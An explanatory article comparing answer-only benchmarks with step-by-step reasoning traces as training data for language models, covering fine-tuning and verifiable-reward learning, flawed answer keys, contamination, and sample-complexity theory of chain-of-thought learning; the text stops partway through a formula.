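# Answer-only benchmarks and step-by-step traces as training data for language models

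## What does an answer-only benchmark record, and what does a trace add?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) that could come next. Software then picks one, appends it and repeats the step. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. In post-training, they use much smaller and more selective data to teach it to follow instructions and work through problems. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe post-training as a primary driver of recent progress in reasoning models and say that the choice of data often determines whether it succeeds.

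Researchers track language models' progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that many models attempt under the same rules. Most reasoning benchmarks are answer-only datasets: each question comes with a final answer but nothing about how to reach it. This format suits measurement because a grader has to run thousands of times, and comparing two short strings takes almost no compute and leaves little room for dispute. A training example, however, has to give the model either something to imitate or a signal about what to change. A bare answer gives it very little to imitate. It is harder to determine how good a signal the answer provides, and much of the research on reasoning data studies this question.

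### One fraction, five records

Take the problem "simplify 16/64". Someone compiling a dataset could store it in at least five ways.

| Record | What it holds besides the question |
|---|---|
| Answer | 1/4 |
| Worked solution | Divide top and bottom by 16: 16/64 = 1/4. |
| Reasoning trace | Try 3: 16 is not a multiple of 3. Both are even, so halve: 8/32. 8 goes into 32 four times, so 1/4. Check: 4 × 16 = 64. Answer: 1/4. |
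| Trace with step labels | The same five sentences, marked neutral, positive, positive, positive, positive |
| Grading rubric | Two points for dividing top and bottom by a common factor; one point for reaching lowest terms; no points for any method that deletes digits |

The worked solution is a finished product, like one in a textbook, and doesn't show where the 16 came from. The trace records the search, including a divisor that fails, a smaller step that works, and a multiplication that confirms the result. The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, note that researchers often split traces at sentences or blank lines. The table splits them at sentences.

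Another trace reads, "Both numbers contain a 6. Cancel the two sixes: 1/4. Answer: 1/4." The answer is right, but the method is invalid because it cancels the last digit of the numerator against the matching first digit of the denominator. It also correctly reduces 26/65 to 2/5, but for 13/39 it gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. The method applies to 360 fractions below one with two-digit numerators and denominators and no zeros, and it is right on four of them: 16/64, 26/65, 19/95 and 49/98.

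A rollout is a model's complete attempt at a problem. It is a false positive if its final answer is correct but its reasoning is unsound, because a check on the answer alone would pass it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the false positives of one small model into six types, so the problem extends well beyond digit tricks. But a large set of answers doesn't necessarily have the same weakness as a single answer. A model that applied the digit rule to all 360 fractions would score about 1 per cent, which would reveal that something was wrong without anyone reading its traces.

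### Learning by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the tokens of given example outputs. The procedure is the same next-token prediction as in the first stage of training, on a smaller and better dataset. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, derives the quantity that training tries to make small:

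$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the example text, $s_t$ is everything before it, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gives to $a_t$ after $s_t$. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if its probability is near 1, and a lot if its probability is small. Each update shifts the model's parameters to make the exact text of the example more probable. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually start the sum at the first token of the response, so that the model learns to produce responses and not questions.

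The records differ in how many terms they add to the sum. Suppose each word, number and punctuation mark is one token, which is roughly how real systems divide text. The answer "1/4" then has three tokens, the worked solution 15 and the trace 48. If the model gives probability one half to each of the three answer tokens, the loss is 3 × 0.693, or about 2.08. Training will lower this loss, but the three terms are the same whether the model gets to 1/4 by division, by cancelling sixes or by having memorised the item. The trace gives the model 45 more tokens to learn from, including those where the writer looks for a common factor, chooses to halve and decides to check.

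The ratio of 48 to 3 overstates the gain, though. A token the model already predicts with probability 0.99 contributes 0.01 to the loss, while one it predicts with probability 0.05 contributes 3.0. After "multiple", the word "of" is close to certain, so training on it changes the model very little, and most of what a trace can teach is in the few tokens that are hard to predict.

The SFT loss also contains no term for correctness, so adding the digit-cancelling trace to the training set makes the model more likely to cancel digits, just as a trace that used division would make it more likely to divide. In the good trace, SFT raises the probability of the false start, "Try 3", along with everything after it. That is a flaw only if the developer wants a model that goes straight to the answer rather than one that tries things and drops them.

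### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning needs no example output. The model produces several rollouts on a problem, a scorer gives each one a number, and an update makes the high-scoring rollouts more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Algorithms share this loop but differ in how they turn scores into updates.

The scorer can be a rule. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists signals that a computer can check by itself, including correctness, the share of software tests passed, the validity of a proof and a simulator's score. Researchers call training on such signals reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). For mathematics, the rule is often simple. In *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025), a sampled response earns 1 if its final boxed answer matches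 the stored one and 0 otherwise.

The training signal depends on the scorer as well as the stored answer. Suppose a model produces eight rollouts when asked to simplify 16/64. Five divide correctly and reach 1/4, one cancels the sixes and reaches 1/4, and two stop at 4/16. An exact-match scorer gives 1 to the six that reach 1/4 and 0 to the other two, so the update favours all six, including the one that cancelled the sixes. A scorer that compares numerical values gives 1 to all eight, because 4/16 equals 1/4, so the scores don't distinguish between them.

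In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own trace, whether 48 tokens or 5,000, and the three stored answer tokens are used only to judge it, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce them. The two methods therefore need different data. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) compares both on mathematics problems. Its SFT needs a full response to every question, in this case already split into separate steps, while its pure reinforcement learning needs only a question and an answer. So an answer-only dataset can be used to train a model on full traces, provided the model can already write some that succeed. Each trace receives a single yes or no for the whole text, with no indication of which sentence was responsible.

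Developers commonly use both methods in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe that began with SFT on about a million examples, continued with about a million pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and ended with RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts.

### Outcome and process supervision

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome-based approaches as those that supervise the final result, and process-based approaches as those that supervise each step of the reasoning, including the last. This distinction does not depend on the training method. SFT on a human-written trace is process-based because every step is a target, but SFT on the final answer alone is outcome-based, as is reinforcement learning against an answer check.

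Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use the same two words more narrowly, for the feedback that trains a reward model, a separate model that scores solutions. They leave the model that writes the solutions unchanged. Readers of both papers can easily miss this difference, and a result about scoring solutions does not necessarily apply to a model that learns to write them.

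The step labels in the fraction table follow Lightman and colleagues' scheme. Their human labellers mark a step positive if it is correct and reasonable, negative if it is incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it is ambiguous, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. "Try 3" fits that description. In the digit-cancelling trace, the first sentence is true and the second is labelled negative. Labelling stops there because the scheme only provides supervision up to the first error.

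For most rollouts, process supervision adds only modest information to outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues point out that when a solution is sound, both indicate that every step is correct. When the answer is wrong, both show that a mistake exists, and process supervision also shows where it is. But when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer, a false positive, the outcome label is wrong about the reasoning, and a step label can correct it.

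However, a step can be good in more than one sense. Lee and Hockenmaier separate validity (the step contains no error) from utility (the step helps to reach the correct answer). In the fraction problem, "Cancel the two sixes" is invalid but leads directly to the correct answer, while "Try 3: 16 is not a multiple of 3" is valid but barely helps the solver. A common estimate of utility is the chance of reaching the stored answer from a given step. This estimate is cheap because it needs no human labeller, but it would give the invalid cancellation the highest score. Anyone using step labels has to know which of the two properties they describe.

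### What published datasets store

Two of the best-known mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, include worked solutions as well as final answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 7,500 of them for training. Each problem takes two to eight steps. The problem writers also wrote solutions in ordinary language and were told to explain their work as fully as possible. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 competition problems, 7,500 of them for training. Each comes with a full solution, which the paper explicitly presents as teaching material.

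Those solutions are not used at test time. A program scoring MATH extracts the boxed final answer, standardizes its format and compares it with the answer key, ignoring everything before the box. GSM8K scoring likewise depends on the final number. Both datasets therefore contain worked solutions for training and an answer key for testing. The worked solutions resemble those in a textbook, and the published examples proceed directly to the answer without any mistaken steps.

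Other collections give answers without step-by-step solutions. Cobbe and colleagues note that Dolphin18K, an older set of 18,000 word problems, gives solutions only as equations or final answers. The DeepMind Mathematics Dataset contains items such as the division of 1136975704 by −142121963, with the answer −8 and no working. Some training sets are also answer-only. DAPO-Math-17K, which was built for reinforcement learning, contains 17,000 competition-style problems with integer answers. According to *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), which trains on it, the set supports answer-level rewards and requires no reference traces.

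OpenR1-Math-220k, at the other end, pairs problems with long, full traces written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) trains on traces from a version with about 45,000 problems, from which earlier researchers had removed traces that had wrong answers or were longer than 8,192 tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* uses the same dataset for its reinforcement learning, which needs only the questions and answers.

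A benchmark can also store and score intermediate steps if the route is fixed. *PROCBENCH* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024) gives the model an explicit procedure, such as deleting listed letters from a string one at a time, and stores the string after every deletion. One measure counts how many of the model's steps match the stored sequence before the first deviation, and another checks only the final state. This kind of stepwise scoring doesn't suit fraction problems, which can have several valid routes. Halving four times and dividing once by 16 are both sound, but a scorer that accepted only one stored sequence would reject the other. Averaged over the ProcBench tasks, the final-state measure behaved almost identically to the stepwise ones, probably because a fully specified procedure leaves little room for a lucky shortcut. For such tasks, an answer-only record is nearly as good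 a measure as a stepwise one. It is a worse measure when several routes, good and bad, lead to the same answer.

Developers now train models on more than mathematics. In a survey of more than 150 studies and system reports, Li and colleagues sort reasoning data by what verifies each record because, they argue, a subject label like "maths" or "code" gives little information about the training signal.

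| Kind of verification | What does the checking | Typical material | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic | A matching rule, a run of the code or a proof checker | Mathematics answers, programs, formal proofs | A result can pass for spurious reasons |
| Environmental | The state of a website, app or code repository | Goals, actions, observations, file changes | Cleaned-up transcripts lose the failures |
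| Judgement-required | A person or model applying stated criteria | Medical, factual and safety questions; rubrics | Gains may reflect one judge's preferences |

A second, separate classification is based on where feedback enters: at the final answer, at an intermediate step, at a single action and the change it causes, or at a whole episode of work. The bare 1/4 is programmatic, with feedback at the final answer. The labelled trace has feedback at the intermediate step, and the rubric needs a judge. No version of the fraction problem is environmental, because simplifying 16/64 changes nothing in the world. Fixing a fault in a software repository is environmental, and the useful record includes the starting files, each command and its output, and the tests that decide success.

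The survey reran no experiments, so its scheme can describe records but cannot rank them by how well they train models. It does warn that transcripts prepared for SFT on such tasks often omit failed actions, retries and recoveries, the parts that show which action made the difference. In the fraction example, "Try 3" is a small instance of the same material, and an editor turning the trace into a worked solution would cut it first.

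## What goes wrong when a benchmark is used as training data?

People who build a benchmark choose its questions to measure models. They keep the test short so that it takes little compute to run, make it hard enough to separate strong models, and ask for a number or a letter that a program can check. These choices cause trouble when a developer trains a model on the questions. Wrong answer keys do more damage in training than in scoring, and the test no longer measures what a model can do once the model has trained on it.

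### Few questions, and mostly hard ones

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that has become a standard test of language models, has 30 problems a year. GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, has 198. Testers can manage with so few because they can run the same questions repeatedly. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on the 2024 AIME, where each problem was worth 3.3 points, and found that changing only the random seed could move a score by up to 15 percentage points. Averaging over ten runs made the scores much steadier, but repetition doesn't give a learner any new problems. DAPO-Math-17K, the answer-only training set, has more than 500 times as many problems as one year's AIME.

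A model that already answers most of the questions has even less to learn from them. GPT-6 Astra ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3 per cent, so it gets about seven questions wrong. A small set can still be enough if its records contain more than answers. Li and colleagues cite two small collections of demonstrations that brought out strong reasoning, but only in models that already had the underlying skill.

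Benchmark builders also discard easy questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) has 2,500 questions across many subjects. Its organisers tested submitted questions on existing models and threw out any exact-match question that a model got right (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) went further in *FrontierMath Erdős* and chose 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 per cent) with a budget of $300 per problem.

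This selection keeps a test informative for longer, but it removes the easier problems a model could start learning from. If a model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Difficulty also depends on the model, so the same problem can be too hard for one, useful for a second and too easy for a third. HLE's filter reflects the models available when contributors wrote the questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven newer models scored between 20 and 40 per cent on the original questions, so models can now answer some of HLE.

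### Wrong answer keys

Discarding the questions that models get right raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If a question's key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and the question stays in. If contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 with wrong keys, and a model solves 80 per cent of the other 950, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The error rate rises from 5 per cent to about 21.

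Audits of HLE have found rates at least that high. The research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29 per cent of HLE's biology and chemistry answers to be incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Experts had spent only a few minutes on each question. Zhai and colleagues reviewed the whole set, accepting 668 items as released, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 undecided. Some of the repaired items had a fault only in the accompanying solution, so not all 1,143 had wrong answer keys. Where the repair changed the question or the answer, models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points.

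Among the HLE mathematics items that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues found that 37 per cent of the answers and 66 per cent of the solutions were invalid. Standard scoring ignores the solutions, so mistakes in them don't affect the results. A developer who trained on HLE's solutions because they contain more information than its answers would be using the less reliable part of the dataset.

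Other benchmarks have similar problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an AI auditor flagged 279 of 1,047 test items in MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, as likely errors. Reported error rates are lower for some widely used sets. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives a rate of about 6.7 per cent for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the website LabIndex reports an Epoch AI estimate that at least 90 per cent of GPQA Diamond is valid.

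A benchmark can tolerate some wrong answer keys. If 10 per cent of the keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores about 90 per cent, and every other model loses points on the same questions. *Lie to Me* argues for this reason that label errors don't affect comparisons between the models it tests. This is reasonable when the models' scores are far apart, but less so when they are near the maximum, where a few faulty questions can decide the ranking.

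In training, a wrong key changes the model. A common form of reinforcement learning, which Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use for their main experiments, compares each rollout with the others on the same problem:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$, and $\hat{A}_i$ sets how strongly the update favours or discourages it. Suppose the key wrongly gives 16/64 as 1/6. Seven of eight rollouts reach 1/4 and get a reward of 0, while one wrongly reaches 1/6 and gets 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so $\hat{A}_i$ is +2.65 for the faulty rollout and −0.38 for each correct one. If no rollout had reached 1/6, the rewards would all have been equal and the problem would have had no effect. A wrong key therefore does most harm when the model sometimes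 makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

Zhu and Kang tested a severe case of wrong answer keys, in which the keys were a model's own wrong answers. Earlier researchers had reported that such keys did little harm, but Zhu and Kang rechecked the data and found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong keys were right. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 per cent lower than after training on clean data. Given several attempts at each problem, it also solved fewer problems than it had before training. When only a tenth of the keys were wrong, the loss was 1.5 per cent. Zhu and Kang also tested five modified training algorithms with half the keys wrong, and none made up the lost accuracy.

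*Rate or Fate?* (2026) takes a milder view of noisy rewards. It describes a checker by one number, J, which is the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. When J is above zero, noise mainly slows learning. When J is below zero, wrong answers become more common until they dominate. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, the turning point was where the theory predicted.

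Calculating J for each question makes the two papers easier to reconcile. A dataset with 10 per cent wrong keys and an otherwise good checker has a J well above zero overall, which fits the small loss that Zhu and Kang measured. But on a question whose key is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong one. If the model sometimes gives that wrong answer, J is negative for that question, so the model can learn the error while improving on the dataset as a whole.

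### Answers a program can check

Even a correct answer key can restrict what a dataset teaches. Most benchmarks ask for a number or a choice among options. To study what this leaves out, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, removed the options from multiple-choice questions whose answers were objects such as equations or matrices. OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1 to 57.2 per cent, and Qwen3-235B, a large open model, fell from 69.3 to 53.7. Some fall is inevitable because the options contain information. But in one example, Qwen3-235B had used the options to work backwards, and without them it made false assumptions and reached a wrong answer.

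The same researchers then built the Principia Collection, an answer-only training set of 248,748 problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the problems and answered each one eight times, and the researchers kept a problem only if at least five answers agreed. Reinforcement learning on this collection raised four models' scores by 7 to 18 points on PrincipiaBench, a new benchmark with the same kinds of answers.

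To isolate the effect of format, Aggarwal and colleagues generated two more sets on the same subjects, one with numerical answers and one with multiple-choice answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on each set separately.

| Answers in the training set | PrincipiaBench | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3 | 18.1 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
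| Mathematical objects | 29.7 | 43.6 | 22.7 | 31.8 |
| Numbers | 27.3 | 43.5 | 27.0 | 31.2 |
| Options | 25.0 | 29.3 | 17.7 | 25.2 |

Training on options gave the worst results, even on GPQA Diamond, which is itself multiple-choice. A shortage of data doesn't explain this, because the options set was the largest of the three. The researchers suspect that the model was rewarded for working backwards from the options. Training on numerical answers worked almost as well overall as training on mathematical objects, and better on the AIME. For this model, then, the experiment gives a good reason to avoid training on options alone, but only a weak reason to avoid training on numerical answers.

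Numerical answers are also more practical because a simple program can check them reliably. Math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, failed to match −4ni with −4in because the symbols were in a different order and the two answers wrote i differently. When it supplied the rewards for training on the Principia Collection, the average across eight tests was only 16.3. A small model trained to check answers agreed with human judges on 83 per cent of a set of difficult cases, but the model trained on its rewards averaged 9.5, lower than before training. Using GPT-OSS-120B as the checker produced the 31.8 in the table. On DeepScaleR, a competition-mathematics training set with mostly numerical answers, the three checkers gave similar results, between 28.7 and 30.5. Models can therefore learn slightly more from richer answers, but a poor checker can eliminate the gain.

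### Losing the test

Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. It can happen by accident, such as when people post benchmark questions online and a developer later collects those pages for pre-training. A high score may then reflect memorized answers, and comparisons between models become unfair because some were trained on more of the test than others.

One defence is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that benchmark creators put in their files. Model developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen the files. The method fails when someone copies the questions without the string, or when a developer doesn't filter.

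Another defence is to keep the questions private, although a lower score on a private test does not prove contamination. Imbue's *Sanitized open-source datasets for natural language and code understanding* describes private versions of 11 public benchmarks, with questions that annotators wrote by hand. Most results were similar on the public and private versions. On HellaSwag and MultiRC, models that had trained on the public data scored lower on the private versions, but Imbue attributed this to differences in the material. Its private HellaSwag, for example, drew on a much wider range of web pages than the original, which used WikiHow.

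Open problems avoid this difficulty until someone solves them, because there is no solution to leak. Epoch AI reports that the training data of every model it had evaluated by late October 2026 ended before anyone solved any of the FrontierMath Erdős problems. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of them. Epoch AI has published the proof and a full transcript of the model's reasoning for some of its own successful runs. These are much richer training examples than a bare answer, but those problems will no longer be a fair test of future models trained on this material.

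Developers can also overfit to a test without training on it, by choosing settings or saved versions of a model according to their test scores. In April 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues looked for overfitting by rerunning published models under the same conditions on the 2024 AIME and the newer 2025 one. Most models scored lower on the 2025 exam, so the table shows how many percentage points each of seven models gained over its starting model.

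| Model | Training | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning | +16.4 | +15.7 |
| s1.1 | SFT on traces | +6.7 | +13.7 |
| OpenThinker | SFT on traces | +18.2 | +18.7 |

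The first two gains disappeared on the newer exam and the third shrank, while the gains from SFT held or grew. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning was more prone to overfitting, with DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero as exceptions. The evidence is suggestive, but each exam has only 30 problems, and these models' scores had standard deviations of 2.5 to 6.6 points across seeds. The two SFT models also learned from traces by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so some of their advantage may come from the teacher rather than the training method.

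More recent results look better for reinforcement learning. In 2026 experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, training on the Principia Collection raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base by 7.5 points on the 2024 exam and 7.1 on the 2025 one. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 10.2 and 13.8 points. The researchers used separate validation questions to select the saved versions of their models, and noted that several earlier projects had used the AIME for this purpose. Open Reasoner Zero was one of those projects and its gains held up, so the choice of validation set can't be the whole explanation.

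### Does a separate training split solve the problem?

Many benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, come with separate training questions, and the competition problems in DeepScaleR's training data serve a similar purpose for the AIME. A developer can train on these questions and still use the test set to evaluate the model, provided the training set contains no test questions or close copies of them. A large training set also solves the problem of having too few questions to train on.

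A separate training split does much less to fix the other defects. Randomly dividing one pool of questions gives the training half the same range of difficulty and the same answer format as the test half. Deliberately including easier problems in the training split can fill the gap left by selection.

Models trained on a benchmark also learn from its wrong answers. Zhu and Kang examined the training split of BIRD, a benchmark for turning ordinary questions into database queries. They took a random sample of 600 items, none of them test questions, and found errors in 372 (62 per cent). They corrected the items by hand, then trained five models on the original and corrected versions. On a separately corrected test, the models trained on the corrected items were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent more accurate.

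## How much can a learner infer from final answers alone?

Even if a developer fixes these defects and has a large training set in which every answer is right, the records still leave out how to reach the answers. Learning theorists have studied the effects of this omission using a model of language models simple enough to prove theorems about. A learner given only answers can need more examples. It can also be much harder to compute a rule that fits the examples, even when there are enough of them.

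### A next-token rule, run T times

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, set up the model that most of this research uses ("chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace). They reduce a language model to a next-token generator, a fixed rule $f$ that takes any string of tokens and returns one more token. The rule runs $T$ times, each time on the input $x$ and everything it has produced so far:

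$$z_t = f(x, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1}), \qquad t = 1, \ldots, T$$

The tokens $z_1$ to $z_T$ are the trace, and the last token, $z_T$, is the answer. The same rule applies at every step, just as a language model uses the same parameters for every token.

The learner starts with a class of candidate rules, one of which produced the training data. An answer-only example consists of the input $x$ and the final token $z_T$, while a trace example consists of $x$ and all $T$ tokens. In both cases, the test scores only the learner's prediction of the last token for new inputs.

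A very small class of rules shows the difference between final answers and traces. Suppose the tokens are 0 and 1, and the token a rule appends depends only on the last two. Each rule is then a table with four entries (what to append after 00, 01, 10 and 11), so there are 16 rules. If the true rule appends 1 when the last two tokens differ and 0 when they match, then starting from 10 and running for four steps produces 1, 1, 0, 1. The answer-only example gives just the last token, "10 gives 1", which is consistent with five of the 16 rules. The trace example, "10 gives 1101", is consistent with only two. Those two differ in what they append after 00, which doesn't occur in this run.

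This learner only receives records, so the results below don't cover reinforcement learning, which needs a theory of its own.

### Sample complexity and VC dimension

The sample complexity of a problem is the number of examples a learner needs to be fairly sure of making few mistakes. It depends on the acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$ on new inputs, the acceptable probability $\delta$ of failing because of an unlucky sample, and how varied the class of rules is.

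For a finite class, the logarithm of the number of rules measures variety. For an infinite class, theorists use the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is at least θ" can give either answer for 3, depending on θ, but no θ gives yes to 3 and no to 5. The same limit applies to any two numbers, so the VC dimension is 1, even though there are infinitely many rules. In a class with a high VC dimension, a learner can know the answers to many inputs without being able to predict the next one.

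When each example is an input with a yes-or-no answer, the number of examples needed is, up to a constant factor,

$$m = \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. The open question was what happens when a simple rule, with a small $d$, runs for thousands of steps before it gives an answer.

### Does longer reasoning need more examples?

Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of training examples needed to learn from answers alone grows at most in proportion to $d \times T$. They also constructed classes for which it does grow this fast. For any learning method, these classes contain a true rule that the learner will probably get wrong on at least a quarter of new inputs if it is trained on fewer than $dT/2$ answers. With traces, the number of examples needed grows only with $d \log T$.

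The proof compares how many strings the rule might have been applied to with and without a trace. A trace shows exactly which $T$ strings these were, so $m$ traces amount to $mT$ ordinary one-step examples. Without the trace, the rule could have been applied to any of about $2^T$ intermediate strings for each input. Sample complexity depends on the logarithm of these counts, which gives $\log T$ with traces and $T$ without.

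*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives an example of the worst case. Each rule in its class has an infinite hidden sequence of bits. If the input matches the start of the sequence, the rule appends the next bit, and otherwise it appends 0. The class has VC dimension 1. Suppose $T$ is 100 and the hidden sequence starts with 100 zeros. On an input of $k$ zeros, where $k$ is between 1 and 100, the rule appends the next 100 bits of the sequence, so the answer is bit $k + 100$. The answers for these inputs are therefore bits 101 to 200, which can be anything. Each answer reveals one of these bits and nothing about the other 99, whereas a single trace on the input of 100 zeros reveals all of them.

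Most classes may need fewer examples than this. By limiting where the hidden sequence can contain ones, Hanneke and colleagues built classes for which the required number of examples grows with $T$ at essentially any rate between constant and linear. If the ones can only be at positions spaced like the square numbers, the number grows with the square root of $T$. They also proved that no measure like the VC dimension can identify, with a usable bound, the classes where growth is slower than linear. Answer-only training therefore doesn't always need $T$ times as many examples, and there is no general test of how many a given class needs.

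Finite classes are an important exception. Joshi and colleagues showed that for a class of $|\mathcal{F}|$ rules,

$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln(1/\delta)\right)$$

examples are enough, with or without traces and however long the reasoning is. Every model stored on a computer belongs to a finite class, because its parameters have a limited number of digits. However, the class is so large that the formula has little practical use. For a model with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each, it gives about nine trillion examples at an error rate of 1 per cent. Developers get useful results from thousands. The theorems can identify what makes answer-only learning expensive, but they can't tell a developer how many examples to collect.

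### Traces remove the dependence on length

Joshi and colleagues left open whether the $\log T$ for traces was necessary. In April 2026, Hanneke and colleagues proved that it wasn't. For any class of binary next-token rules with a finite VC dimension, the number of traces needed is at most

$$m = \frac{c}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $c$ depends on the class but not on $T$. Their method picks out a small part of the training data from which it can reconstruct a rule that fits the rest.

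No method can beat $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ in general, because $T = 1$ is ordinary learning. The new bound had an extra factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and $c$ was roughly $d$ times the dual VC dimension, a related measure that swaps the roles of rules and inputs. The dual VC dimension can be as large as $2^{d+1}$, or 2,048 for $d = 10$. Hanneke and colleagues could remove both factors for some families, including linear rules, but didn't know whether this was always possible.

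Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proved in July that learning to write a long trace takes no more examples than learning to predict one token. For binary tokens, Li's bound on the number of examples matches the best possible one up to a constant. The bound holds even if a single wrong token anywhere in the trace counts as failure. It also covers traces that end with a stop token and traces that include the output of tools.

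Nobody could run Li's learner in practice, because for each new test input it builds a graph of all the combinations of traces that the candidate rules could produce on that input and the training inputs. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, November 2026) achieves the same rate for binary tokens with a much simpler method. The learner draws random samples from the training set, fits one predictor to the traces in each sample, and chooses every token by majority vote. For traces of 10,000 tokens and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the paper's formula gives 19 predictors. The learner can then distil these into one predictor using extra unlabelled inputs.

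| Result | How the learner works | Traces needed, leaving out constants and $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Picks any rule that reproduces every training trace | $d \log T \log(1/\varepsilon) / \varepsilon$ |
| Hanneke and colleagues | Reconstructs a rule from a small part of the data | $d\,d^{*} \log(1/\varepsilon) / \varepsilon$, with $d^{*}$ the dual VC dimension (smaller log factors omitted) |
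| Li | Builds a new graph for each test input | $d / \varepsilon$ |
| Altabaa and colleagues | Takes a majority vote at each token | $d / \varepsilon$ |

The vote helps because only most of the predictors have to be right at each step, and different ones can fail at different steps, whereas a single predictor has to be right at all $T$ steps. Li proved that a learner who picks one rule that fits the traces can still need $\log T$ times as many examples. This result is closer to developers' situation, since they usually train a single model. The extra factor grows slowly. Going from 100 to 10,000 steps doubles $\log T$, whereas a requirement proportional to $T$ would grow a hundredfold.

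### How many answers is one trace worth?

Traces can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs when the length of the reasoning makes no difference, as in a finite class of rules, because two rules may nearly always agree on the answer but reach it by different steps. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) defines a measure of how much traces help in this way.

Call a rule a rival if its answers are wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The learner needs enough examples to rule out every rival. For each rival $h$, take the probability that $h$ and the true rule produce both the same trace and the same answer on a random input. The CoT information is

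$$\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon) = \min_{\text{rivals } h} \; -\ln \Pr[\,h \text{ and the true rule match in full}\,]$$

The minimum picks out the rival that is hardest to tell apart from the true rule. The number of traces that suffices for a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ is then

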